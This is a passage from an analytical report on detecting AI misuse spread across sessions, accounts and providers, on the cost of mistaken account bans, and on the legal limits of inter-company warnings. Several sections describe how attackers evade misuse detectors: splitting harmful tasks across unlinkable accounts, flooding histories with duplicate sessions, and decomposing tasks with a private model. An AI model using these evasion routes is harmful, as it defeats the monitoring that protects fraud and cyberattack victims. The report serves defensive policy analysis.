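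The averages hide large differences. Dividing the task did not noticeably help against GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance.

Isak and Dressman then compared three detectors on 336 sets of sessions. The first judged each session separately and found only 44.6% of the attacks. The second judged the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions together and found 72%. Magnet, which adds each session's products to the user's list, found 75%. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and the list added only three percentage points.

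The list did have an advantage when an attacker filled the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the second detector's success fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. The copies add nothing to Magnet's list, but they can push other evidence out of a selection of 20 messages. But Magnet recognises only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, so it could miss a new kind of scheme.

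### Misuse spread over accounts

All of these detectors require information about which requests belong together. Only one of the four studies tests what happens when the provider doesn't have it.

| Study | What the detector examines together | What it assumes about identity |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | One user's prompts | The provider can trace them to a stable account |
| Isak and Dressman | One user's sessions | The attacker keeps one user ID |
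| Pramod and colleagues | One conversation | The whole attack takes place in that conversation |
| Sun and colleagues | Everything the service receives | The attacker can use accounts that the service can't link |

Sun and colleagues explain the difficulty with two imaginary worlds. In both, three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task. In the first world, the accounts belong to one person, who combines the answers. In the second, they belong to three strangers who each had an ordinary reason to ask. The service receives the same requests in both worlds, so any rule it follows will produce the same decisions. Better analysis of the prompts can't help, because the harm depends on what happens to the answers afterwards.

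They also worked out the best that any defence could do if attackers and innocent users look equally new to the service and each part gets only one attempt. Let B be the average number of innocent requests the service is willing to block, and D the number it would have to block to stop every harmful task. The lowest success rate it can guarantee for the attacker's best task is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

Sun and colleagues apply this to 91 programming tasks, which have 365 parts in total, with one innocent request for each part. Stopping a task requires blocking only one of its parts, so D is 91. The service can therefore stop every attack by blocking 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or about 25%. If it will block only 1%, the attacker still succeeds 96% of the time.

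The practical tests were also discouraging. Sun and colleagues gathered 11,393 innocent requests for the same parts and tried ten defences, including one that had an exact record of which request supplied each part. Each defence was allowed to block at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic, and none stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task new to the defences, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time within two attempts.

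This is close to a worst case, because Sun and colleagues designed the tests so that nothing visible distinguished an attacker's request from an innocent one. Brown and colleagues expect real attackers to have a harder time. New accounts cost money and may need new payment details, and switching between them can itself leave a suspicious pattern. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic left such traces, but they needed an enormous number of requests, and someone who needs only five answers from five accounts leaves much less evidence.

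Sun and colleagues did find a favourable case, in which innocent users keep returning through accounts the service recognises and attackers always arrive through new ones. The service can then restrict newcomers and leave almost everyone else alone. This advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from what the service blocks. Lasting protection would need something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a real cost for each new account or control over how people use the answers.

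### What shared signals could add

A filtering request can supply one of those links. In the phishing example, the application inferred from the shared payment card that two accounts probably had one owner. If the application named both accounts in its status report, the reseller could check whether the same card had paid for accounts with its other customers.

Linking accounts across developers could matter even more. Suppose a phisher gets a fake login page from one company's model and the email from another's. Each company has only half of the evidence, and neither half looks alarming. If both found the same payment card in their records, they could merge their Magnet lists without exchanging any prompts, and the merged list might be long enough to justify a flag. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details, device characteristics and network addresses, but they leave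 the testing to future work. They also expect that an attacker would succeed more often by sending each step to whichever company's model is least likely to refuse it, but they did not test this.

Published reports also reach other developers, but slowly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. Anthropic hopes the cases will help other developers spot similar patterns, but the report came out in September, months after the earliest cases.

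Shared signals can't cover misuse that runs entirely on a private model, because no provider has a record of it. Private models also make misuse harder to detect when the attacker uses a hosted model too. In the attacks that Brown et al. and Sun et al. tested, the attacker's own model split up the task and combined the answers. The hosted model received only the pieces, so no provider logged the steps that would have revealed the attacker's purpose.

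A capable private model may not need the hosted one. When Brown and colleagues gave their biology questions to Qwen3-235B, a freely downloadable model, it answered 73% correctly by itself. Splitting the questions and consulting GPT-5 also produced 73%, while consulting Gemini 2.5 raised the score to 85%. Qwen3-235B's score by itself may be inflated, because a Qwen3 model was among those whose agreement determined the correct answers.

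## What a mistaken block costs

A payment card or network address that helps two companies find the same phisher can also lead them to block the same innocent customer. The damage depends partly on how severe the block is. Pushback can act quickly because its limits are gentle, so a mistake does little harm. Mahajan and colleagues add in a footnote that shutting traffic off completely requires much more confidence.

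### Dropped packets and suspended accounts

A router that limits the wrong aggregate can soon correct the mistake. Once it sets the limit, it can measure the aggregate more accurately than from a sample of dropped packets, and in the simulations it reviewed its limits every five seconds. When the router drops an innocent packet, the sender usually sends it again. In the flash crowd simulation, a short web transfer that lost its first packet finished about six seconds late.

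Resending a prompt doesn't help the holder of a suspended account. If a company's customer service program runs on that account, the program stops answering until the company gets the account back or adapts the program to another provider. Switching won't restore service if the other providers have acted on the same flag. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, a user of Google's coding platform Antigravity wrote that a block had halted conservation work for a non-profit.

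The argument for gentle limits can be put as a formula. Let p be the chance that a flagged account is malicious, H the harm that a restriction prevents if it is, and C the cost of the restriction if it isn't. Restricting the account does more good than harm on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a suspension prevents $10,000 of harm when the flag is right and costs an honest business $10,000 when it is wrong. The suspension is worthwhile only if the flag is more than 50% likely to be right. A daily cap, set above what most honest customers use, might prevent $5,000 of harm and cost an honest customer $100 on average. The cap is worthwhile if the flag is more than about 2% likely to be right.

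A mild restriction doesn't necessarily lower the threshold. If the cap halved both the harm from misuse and the burden of a mistake, the threshold would still be 50%. The cap in the example lowers it because it limits heavy use and hardly affects anyone else. That advantage disappears when a misuser needs only one answer, since a cap then prevents almost no harm.

### When most flags are wrong

When few accounts are malicious, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose Provider A has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It flags 99 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only 9% of its flags are correct. With the costs assumed above, a flag would justify the daily cap but not a suspension.

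Now suppose all these people also use five other providers, and each provider blocks anyone whom Provider A flags. Together, the five providers make 495 more correct blocks and about 5,000 more wrongful ones. Each of the 1,000 innocent people loses all six services because of one detector's mistake.

The outcome is very different if Provider B, one of the five, treats the flag as a reason to run its own detector. If that detector is as accurate as A's and its errors are independent of A's, it flags 98 of the 99 malicious people A flagged and one of the 1,000 innocent ones (0.1%). About 99% of B's blocks are then correct.

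This calculation assumes that the misusers behave equally badly on both services. A phisher who splits the work between A and B may not set off B's detector. If B insists on its own evidence, it loses some of the benefit of linking activity across companies.

It also assumes that A's and B's errors are independent, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. In every row below, B's detector is as accurate as before and mistakenly flags about 1,000 of the million people. The rows differ only in how many of those people A has also flagged.

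| Chance that B also flags an innocent person flagged by A | Innocent people B blocks | Share of B's blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1 | 99% |
| 1% | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 100 | 49% |
| 50% | 500 | 16% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 9% |

If B has a 10% chance of repeating each of A's mistakes, it clears 900 of the 1,000 innocent people, but about half of those it blocks are still innocent. If the chance is 100%, B repeats every mistake and its check protects nobody.

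### Why detectors make the same mistakes

Some honest work looks like misuse to almost any detector. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for its coding tool Codex, lists penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), malware analysis and large-scale scanning as examples of defensive work that uses the same techniques as an attack. A penetration tester flagged by one provider is therefore much more likely than a random customer to be flagged by another. Hugging Face had this problem when commercial models refused to process the records of the July attack.

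The design of the detectors may add to the overlap. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation. If another provider also uses a language model to screen similar prompts, both may flag the same innocent wording.

Detectors that work from different evidence are more useful as a check on each other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined two types of detector to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One is a separate model that reads the conversation. The other, called a linear probe, is a simple calculation on the internal signals of the model writing the reply. The two seemed to pick up different signs of misuse, and using both gave stronger protection than either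 alone. Both detectors belonged to Anthropic, so the result doesn't measure how often two companies' mistakes coincide, the number B would need for the table above.

Provider A's warning can make Provider B more likely to repeat A's mistake. If the warning describes the suspicious activity in detail, B's staff will look for that activity and may read an ambiguous record as confirmation. The two companies' errors can also overlap if both rely on the same list of suspicious payment cards, because a mistake in the list produces two flags that only appear independent.

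### What published error rates count

Cunningham and colleagues report one of the few published figures for a misuse classifier on real traffic. Their system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial run alongside Anthropic's ordinary service. An earlier version had refused 0.38%.

These rates count every exchange the classifier would block, rightly or wrongly. The rate of mistaken blocks must therefore be somewhat lower, though probably not by much if very few people ask about such weapons. The rates also cover only one area of misuse. OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic" (*Cybersecurity checks*) but gives no figure.

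A rate per exchange is also not a rate per account. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of exchanges at random, the chance that it flags an honest account at least once in n exchanges is

1 − (1 − f)^n

The table below treats every flag as a mistake, so it overstates the problem a little.

| Exchanges by an honest account | Chance of at least one flag at 0.05% | Chance at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
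| 1 | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| 100 | 5% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 98% |

A provider that suspended accounts after a single flag would soon lose many of its busiest honest customers, even with the better classifier. Providers therefore tend to wait for repeated flags. That helps a customer with one unlucky prompt, but mistaken flags aren't random. A laboratory that studies dangerous germs may set off the classifier every day and exceed any threshold, while most customers never set it off.

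A "flag" can also come from different stages of the same system. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that used little compute checked all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier, which made the decision. Nearly all of that 10% was harmless. A provider that passed its early flags to another company would be reporting a large share of its ordinary customers, so a filtering request should specify which stage the flag came from.

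### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a set of public pages about the company's practices, includes the number of accounts it bans. The table combines the latest figures with those from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 updates.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
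| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic doesn't explain why bans rose almost eightfold in early 2026 or why appeals succeeded more often. Not all the bans are for misusing a model. Anthropic's help page about appeals also lists opening an account from an unsupported location and breaking the terms of service as reasons for a ban.

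Anthropic overturned 0.4% of its bans in early 2026, but that figure may miss some mistakes because about 96.5% of banned accounts never appealed. Some of their owners may have been innocent people who gave up or went to a competitor. If the accounts that appealed were typical of the rest, about 1.2 million of the bans would have been wrong. That estimate is probably far too high because honest customers have good reason to appeal, while the proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once is unlikely to have appealed for each of them. Anthropic may also have overturned some bans to give a rule-breaker another chance.

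The figures can't be compared directly with the 0.1% error rate assumed for Provider A either, because that rate is a share of all innocent accounts and Anthropic's totals leave out the accounts it didn't ban.

### Google's OpenClaw suspensions

In February 2026, Google cut off Antigravity users who had connected the platform to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. According to VentureBeat, Google said these users had used its Gemini models so heavily that the service got worse for everyone else. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called this "malicious usage", but accepted that some of the users hadn't known they were breaking the rules and promised them a way to regain access. Several users claimed to have lost their entire Google accounts. Google DeepMind said it had cut off only their access to Antigravity.

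Google complained about load, so this case is an unusually close match to the problem pushback was designed for. A cap on each account could have relieved the load without stopping anyone's work. *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity* (2026), a post on Google's forum, objected that the system blocked users instead of applying an ordinary rate limit or sending a warning. Those affected included subscribers to a $250-a-month plan.

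Google later announced on the forum that it was automatically lifting the bans on all affected accounts. One user reports in *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity* being banned again on April 1 while running Google's own command-line tool. The tool had become stuck, and the user suspected that attempts to restart it had looked like abuse. Nobody outside Google can check this explanation, but a program that keeps retrying the same request can resemble an attack.

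### Mistakes at OpenAI and an overbroad order

On June 5, 2026, a fault led OpenAI to suspend some accounts by mistake, according to a copy of its status updates in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) says the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed their owners. It could do this quickly because it controlled all the accounts and a single identifiable fault had affected them.

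OpenAI's mistake in August took longer to fix. Its Daybreak programme gives approved security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced new levels of access on August 10, including Daybreak Blue. About nine days later, some researchers found they had lost access to Daybreak Blue.

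OpenAI says on its troubleshooting page that it corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, adding, "This was our error." It doesn't say whether the process had wrongly approved these people or had wrongly removed people who qualified. It invited the affected users to apply again but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one researcher reports losing access after more than a month, without an email or warning. Support staff confirmed the technical problem and advised the researcher to reapply, but the system rejected the new application. Support then said it could not restore the old approval or change the new result. Another user in the thread exchanged more than 20 messages with support and never learned the reason. These researchers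 kept their ordinary accounts, so they lost less than a suspended customer would, but some of them had been using the withdrawn models in their work.

A restriction can also be too broad because nobody can identify the people it targets. The White House order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June applied only to foreign nationals. eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut everyone out because it couldn't reliably comply with an order about nationality. The ban lasted 19 days, according to TheStreet (2026). The order clearly defined whom it covered, but Anthropic had no dependable way to tell which accounts belonged to those people, so American customers also lost access.

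### Expiry and smaller restrictions

An expiry date on a block protects even innocent customers who never complain. Under OpenAI's rules, API customers of its cybersecurity models can lose access for seven days, or less if support agrees that the block was a mistake. If Provider A in the earlier example used the same rule, each of the 1,000 innocent people would lose at most a week of service. By contrast, OpenAI can't currently lift the block it places on an individual safety identifier for suspicious biological or chemical activity.

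When several companies act on one flag, they need to use the same end date. If each starts its own seven-day block when it receives the request, a customer at the end of a slow chain might lose service after the original provider has restored it. An expiring block also lets someone who did misuse the service return, so it suits cases where the provider can watch the account afterwards.

A provider can also begin with the smallest restriction likely to help. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it sent requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that area. A wrongly suspected programmer still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. OpenAI also planned to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, so that one suspicious prompt would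 not affect the rest of a customer's work.

Under OpenAI's API rules, if an application gives each user a safety identifier, OpenAI may cut off a single user after warnings and human review. If the application doesn't, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. The rules contain no mention of human review for that case, even though it can affect far more people.

### Human review

A person can often clear a customer whom software has wrongly flagged, for instance by checking that a supposed attacker works for a security firm. If reviewers at Provider A spend 15 minutes on each of its 1,099 flags, the work takes about 275 hours. If they confirm 95% of the malicious accounts and clear 95% of the innocent ones, 94 correct blocks and 50 wrongful ones remain. The share of blocks that are correct rises from 9% to 65%.

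Reviewing every ban this way would be impractical for a large provider. Reviewing Anthropic's bans from the first half of 2026 at 15 minutes each would have taken more than 2,700 full-time reviewers. Many of those bans probably don't need it, because thousands of fake accounts opened together are easy to recognise. A provider could instead reserve human review for accounts it wants to report to other companies, since one mistaken report can cut a customer off from several services.

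### Notice and appeal

A customer who receives no notice may not realise that a restriction exists. When OpenAI began rerouting requests to GPT-5.2, it was still preparing the notices that would tell users about the switch, and a participant in its forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained of false cybersecurity alarms. Anthropic faced similar objections in June. It then promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

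The notice also has to give a usable reason. In *Appeal*, a Google subscriber describes being suspended from Antigravity and assuming that OpenClaw was the cause. The subscriber, who had already removed it, promised to follow the rules and got the account back in three days. After a second suspension, the subscriber blamed an extension that automatically sent messages to reset a usage quota. A sentence naming the extension in the first notice could have prevented the second suspension. But a distiller given the same detail would know exactly what to change, so providers have some reason to be vague when they suspect a determined adversary.

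An appeal lets the customer supply information that the detector didn't have, such as a contract for a penetration test, but not every form has room for it. According to *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, Google's form for Antigravity users offered a checkbox and no space to explain. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, delete their account or, with some restrictions, export their data. If Anthropic has paused an organisation, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review. Anthropic warned that replies were taking longer than usual, and a business may not be able to wait.

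Appeals become much harder once a flag has spread. An innocent person blocked by six providers would have to appeal to each of them, and five would have no evidence of their own to reconsider. If the provider that raised the flag granted the appeal, its decision would help with the other five only if it had recorded whom it warned and they acted when it withdrew the flag.

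## Why one company should act on another's request

A company that receives a warning about one of its accounts has to decide whether to investigate before it considers expiry dates or appeals. Investigating takes staff time, and acting on the warning may lose the company a customer. The cases so far differ widely in who could make a request and what the recipient had to do in response.

| Case | Who may ask | How the recipient checks | Must it comply? | What the recipient gains or loses | Time to action |
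|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | The next router downstream | Confirms that the message came from a neighbour | No | Carries less traffic, but may drop its own customers' packets | Seconds, in simulations |
| Blackholing and Flowspec | A neighbouring network | Compares the addresses with its routing records | No | Keeps a customer or partner and carries less traffic | Automatic once a router accepts the request |
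| DOTS | A paying customer | Authenticates the customer and checks the addresses | Within the contract | Earns a fee | Depends on the service |
| Forum warnings | Six member companies | Searches its own records | No | May find the same misuser, at the cost of staff time | Not published |
| Microsoft's reseller rules | Microsoft | Recognises its supplier | Yes, by contract | Keeps its right to resell, but may lose a customer | Immediate if Microsoft suspends the service itself |
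| Okta's reports | Anyone | Uses its own judgement | No | Little direct gain | Cloudflare had acted on one of two addresses by July 16 |
| Microsoft's court orders | A company with a legal claim | Relies on the judge | Yes, by law | Avoids penalties for disobedience | Five months from discovery to lawsuit |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face, had it known whom to ask | Would have searched for the stolen credentials | No | OpenAI could have protected its own systems | OpenAI made the link seven days after the attack ended |

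Requests take effect faster when the recipient needs to know less about the attack. A router can apply a Flowspec rule without anyone reading it, while Cloudflare had to form its own opinion of the services Okta described.

### Who is entitled to ask

A network can safely accept a Flowspec rule from a neighbour because the neighbour is giving up only its own traffic. Some AI requests work the same way. The owner of a stolen API key can ask the provider to cancel it, and an application's operator can ask for a block on one of its own user codes. Similarly, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw two of Anthropic's own models. In each case, the recipient can see from its records that the sender controls what it wants disabled.

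Most requests about misuse concern somebody else's account. A bank targeted by phishing has no claim to the phisher's account with an AI developer, so the developer can't use ownership records to decide whether to restrict that account.

A contract can fill part of this gap by naming who may send requests, how many they may send, and on what grounds. That suits companies that already do business with each other, such as a developer and the cloud platform that sells its models. It rarely helps the victim of an AI agent, who usually has no relationship with the model's provider.

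A signed request would show who sent it. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the recipient uses a matching public key to confirm that the message is genuine and unaltered. This would stop a stranger from writing to AWS in Anthropic's name. Including a request number and an expiry date in the signed text would also stop anyone from reusing an old request. But, like pushback's check that a message came from a neighbour, a signature proves only who sent the request.

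When a request comes from a stranger, the best check is evidence that the recipient can test against its own logs. Suppose a hospital reports that an agent ran 40 unusual commands on its server, and gives the text and time of each. A model provider can search for a session in which its model wrote the same commands in the same order and at the same times. A match would be strong evidence that the commands came from that session, and the provider could then read the session and judge for itself whether it was an attack.

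Matching a report against what the model wrote, and not only what it read, helps the provider catch false reports. A dishonest shop could put a rare string on its public price list, wait for a competitor's price-monitoring agent to read it, and then report an attack. The provider would find the string in the competitor's session, but reading a price list is harmless. In the agent attribution scheme that Chocron and colleagues proposed, only a police force or another registered authority may ask for a search, which makes this trick harder.

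An accredited intermediary could also vouch for people the provider doesn't know. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can name an expert organisation a "trusted flagger" for illegal content, and online platforms must then give its notices priority. The platform still decides how to act on each notice, and the flagger can lose its status if too many of its notices are wrong. A similar body for AI misuse could check a hospital's logs once and send the same request to every provider, so the hospital wouldn't have to convince each one separately. The extra step would take time, though.

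### False reports about a competitor's customer

Suppose Developer A loses a customer, a large software company, to Developer B, and then reports the company to B as a suspected distiller. A's valid signature on the report would prove only that A sent it. The company sends B thousands of similar coding prompts a day, which B's staff may take as confirmation. If B suspends the account, the company may go back to A.

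A could benefit even if B rejects the report. If B replies that it checked the account and found nothing wrong, A learns that the company is B's customer. By reporting many companies, A could work out much of B's customer list. B could protect itself by sending the same acknowledgement every time, whether or not it finds an account. But an honest sender would then never learn whether its warning had worked, which is the information pushback's STATUS messages were meant to provide.

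AITF's limit on the number of requests would stop A from mapping B's customers, but it would do little against a single false report about a valuable account. B could require A to say what it has done about the same user on its own service, though A would have nothing to show if that user had already left or if A had never restricted it. B could also track how often each sender's reports turn out to be right, and review reports from careless senders last.

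Penalties also deter false reports. The Digital Services Act requires a platform to temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who often sends plainly unfounded ones, after first warning them. American copyright law allows damages against someone who knowingly sends a false takedown notice, but it is difficult to prove what the sender knew. A distillation report would raise the same problem, since A could say it had honestly misread a pattern.

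### Who pays for compliance

Even an honest, well-supported request leaves the recipient with the work and the complaints. Companies that regularly help each other may accept this. Suppose two developers each send the other one warning a month. Handling a warning costs the recipient c and is worth b to the sender. If one developer refuses to help, the other stops helping for good. Refusing saves c once, but loses b − c in every later month. If δ is the chance that the relationship lasts another month, helping pays when

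δ ≥ c / b

If a warning costs $2,000 to handle and is worth $10,000 to the sender, each developer should help as long as the exchange has at least a 20% chance of continuing. Long-standing rivals would easily meet that condition.

The argument works only if each side can tell whether the other has helped, and a developer that sends a warning may never learn whether the recipient acted on it. Both sides also need something to offer. A hospital that an agent has attacked may never have a warning to give in return. A large developer might handle ten warnings from a start-up for each one it sends back, which at the same prices would mean spending $20,000 to gain $10,000.

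A contract can shift the cost to the sender. The sender could pay a fee for each investigation, or compensate the recipient when a block turns out to be wrong. Compensation also makes the sender, which usually knows more about the evidence, consider how likely it is to be mistaken. A developer might accept such terms to protect its own model from distillation, but would have less reason to accept them to protect strangers from a scam.

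The law could require recipients to act, but a duty to block on request would give false reports more power. Under American copyright law, for example, a website that promptly removes material after a valid notice keeps its protection from damages, so it has good reason to remove the material before checking the complaint. If the user objects, the website normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues. A business that runs its customer service on an AI account could lose many of its customers if the account were suspended for that long.

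A duty to investigate and reply by a deadline would be safer. The victim would know that someone had looked at the report, and the company that holds the logs would still make the decision. But such a duty could also discourage cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger an obligation to report to a regulator, and a company in that position might prefer that its staff receive no warnings at all.

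### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law treats a warning between competitors differently from an agreement about how to act on it. In the 1925 Supreme Court case *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States*, cement makers had a problem much like distillation spread over several AI developers. They sold builders cement for a particular job at a guaranteed price, and some builders signed contracts with several makers for the same job so that they could get extra cement cheaply if the market price rose. The makers exchanged details of these contracts to catch the duplicates, and also shared information about customers who paid late. The Court found no violation, noting that the makers had not agreed on whom to give credit to and that each had used its own judgement.

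An agreement among AI developers to close any account that one of them had flagged would be harder to defend legally. It could count as a group boycott, which is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A joint ban by the Forum's members would look more serious than one by a few small firms because of the members' combined size.

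A request from Anthropic to AWS is easier to defend because Anthropic is a supplier and AWS is its distributor. Amazon also develops its own models, however, so the two companies are partly competitors.

Companies have little official guidance on where these lines fall. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 24-year-old general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In February 2026, the Justice Department announced that the agencies were considering new guidelines and asked whether these should cover information and data sharing. Just Security reported in August that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed AI safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI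 Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Is the legal obstacle real?

AI companies and their supporters argue that this uncertainty stops useful cooperation. Just Security describes researchers who find a risk that affects a competitor's model but need a lawyer's approval before calling anyone. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a planned collaboration, but the answer often takes months. A favourable answer wouldn't prevent a lawsuit by a private company or a claim under state law.

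The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told the agencies in its comments that the damage from legal risk is hard to see because it consists mostly of collaborations that never happen. It asked them to declare the sharing of cybersecurity threat intelligence presumptively safe. Felstead (2025) similarly argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

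The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, disagrees. "The legal roadblocks are a myth," it wrote in June 2026. It relies on a 2014 joint statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Such information is technical and differs from the prices and output figures that worry competition authorities.

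The group also points to the federal government's automated system for exchanging threat data. The number of participants fell by 65% after 2020, leaving 18 federal and 87 others by 2024. One private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. The group concludes that companies stay away because government exchanges don't give them timely, useful information.

These figures show that legal protection is not enough to make companies share, because the participants had it throughout the decline. They are weaker evidence on whether AI developers need protection, because the federal system distributes technical data widely, whereas an AI developer may want to tell a direct competitor about a paying customer. The 2014 statement applies well to sharing a malicious network address, but a list of suspicious customers is closer to the business information that competitors are supposed to keep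 from each other.

The companies' behaviour supports parts of both arguments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared information about distillation without any special exemption, but the Forum's members did not discuss countermeasures. Legal caution may not be the only reason, since Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. In an endorsement of a bill to protect such exchanges, published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

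The legal obstacle looks small if a warning leaves each recipient to decide for itself, but larger if companies agree to act together. So a developer that checks its own logs before restricting anyone protects itself legally as well as its innocent customers.

### An argument about slowing down

A separate dispute has made an antitrust exemption harder to discuss. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for rival companies to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of AI development. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request "a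 ruse".

Antitrust experts who answered a question in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers, doubted that courts could weigh safety against a loss of competition.

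These objections concern agreements to delay or limit products, which can directly reduce what customers can buy, but a warning about a phisher doesn't have that effect. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

The main bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance in good faith about certain AI security risks. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the release or use of AI, if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing. By September, senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption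 to defense bill* (2026).

The bill would help with some filtering requests and leave others where they are:

- It covers distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by companies they control, if it seriously threatens national security.
- It covers AI that substantially helps someone build or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- It doesn't list ordinary fraud, so a warning about a fake dating app would probably get no protection.

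A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. It would also need internal controls on how else it used the information it received. The bill's protection for exchanging information does not permit boycotts. Developers wanting to jointly ban a distiller might instead try to have the ban covered by the second exemption, as an agreement to limit the use of AI, but they would have to notify the Justice Department before they acted. The July campaign against OpenAI grew within days, so a separate notice for each campaign could come too late.

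### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The bill takes much of its approach from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats with the government and with one another. Under the 2015 Act, these exchanges do not violate antitrust law, and a company that follows the rules is protected from lawsuits over sharing or receiving the information. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act does not require companies to share information or act on it, as Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* notes.

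The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions. The latest keeps its protections in place until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

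Whether the Act covers a warning about an AI account depends on what the account holder was doing. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised effort to harm an information system or the information on it. The attack on Hugging Face clearly qualifies, and an operation that steals passwords probably does too. A scammer who uses a model to write love letters may not be attacking any computer system. The definition also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover the current set of AI security risks, and the sponsors of the new bill say the same.

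The lawsuit protection also covers only sending and receiving a warning. It does not extend to closing an account because of one, the step that matters most to an innocent customer. A provider that does this has to rely on its own contract with the customer.

### Users' messages and personal data

Besides the antitrust limits on what competitors may agree to, privacy law limits what they may tell each other about their users. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Exceptions apply, for example, when a user consents or when disclosure is necessary to protect the company's own rights or property. The exception for rights or property fits a case where someone is distilling a developer's model better than one where a customer is cheating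 pensioners.

The Act is less strict about other customer records. A company may give these to anyone except a government body, which can normally get them only with a legal order or in an emergency. A company can therefore share a network address or hashed card number more easily than a prompt, and more easily with a competitor than with the police.

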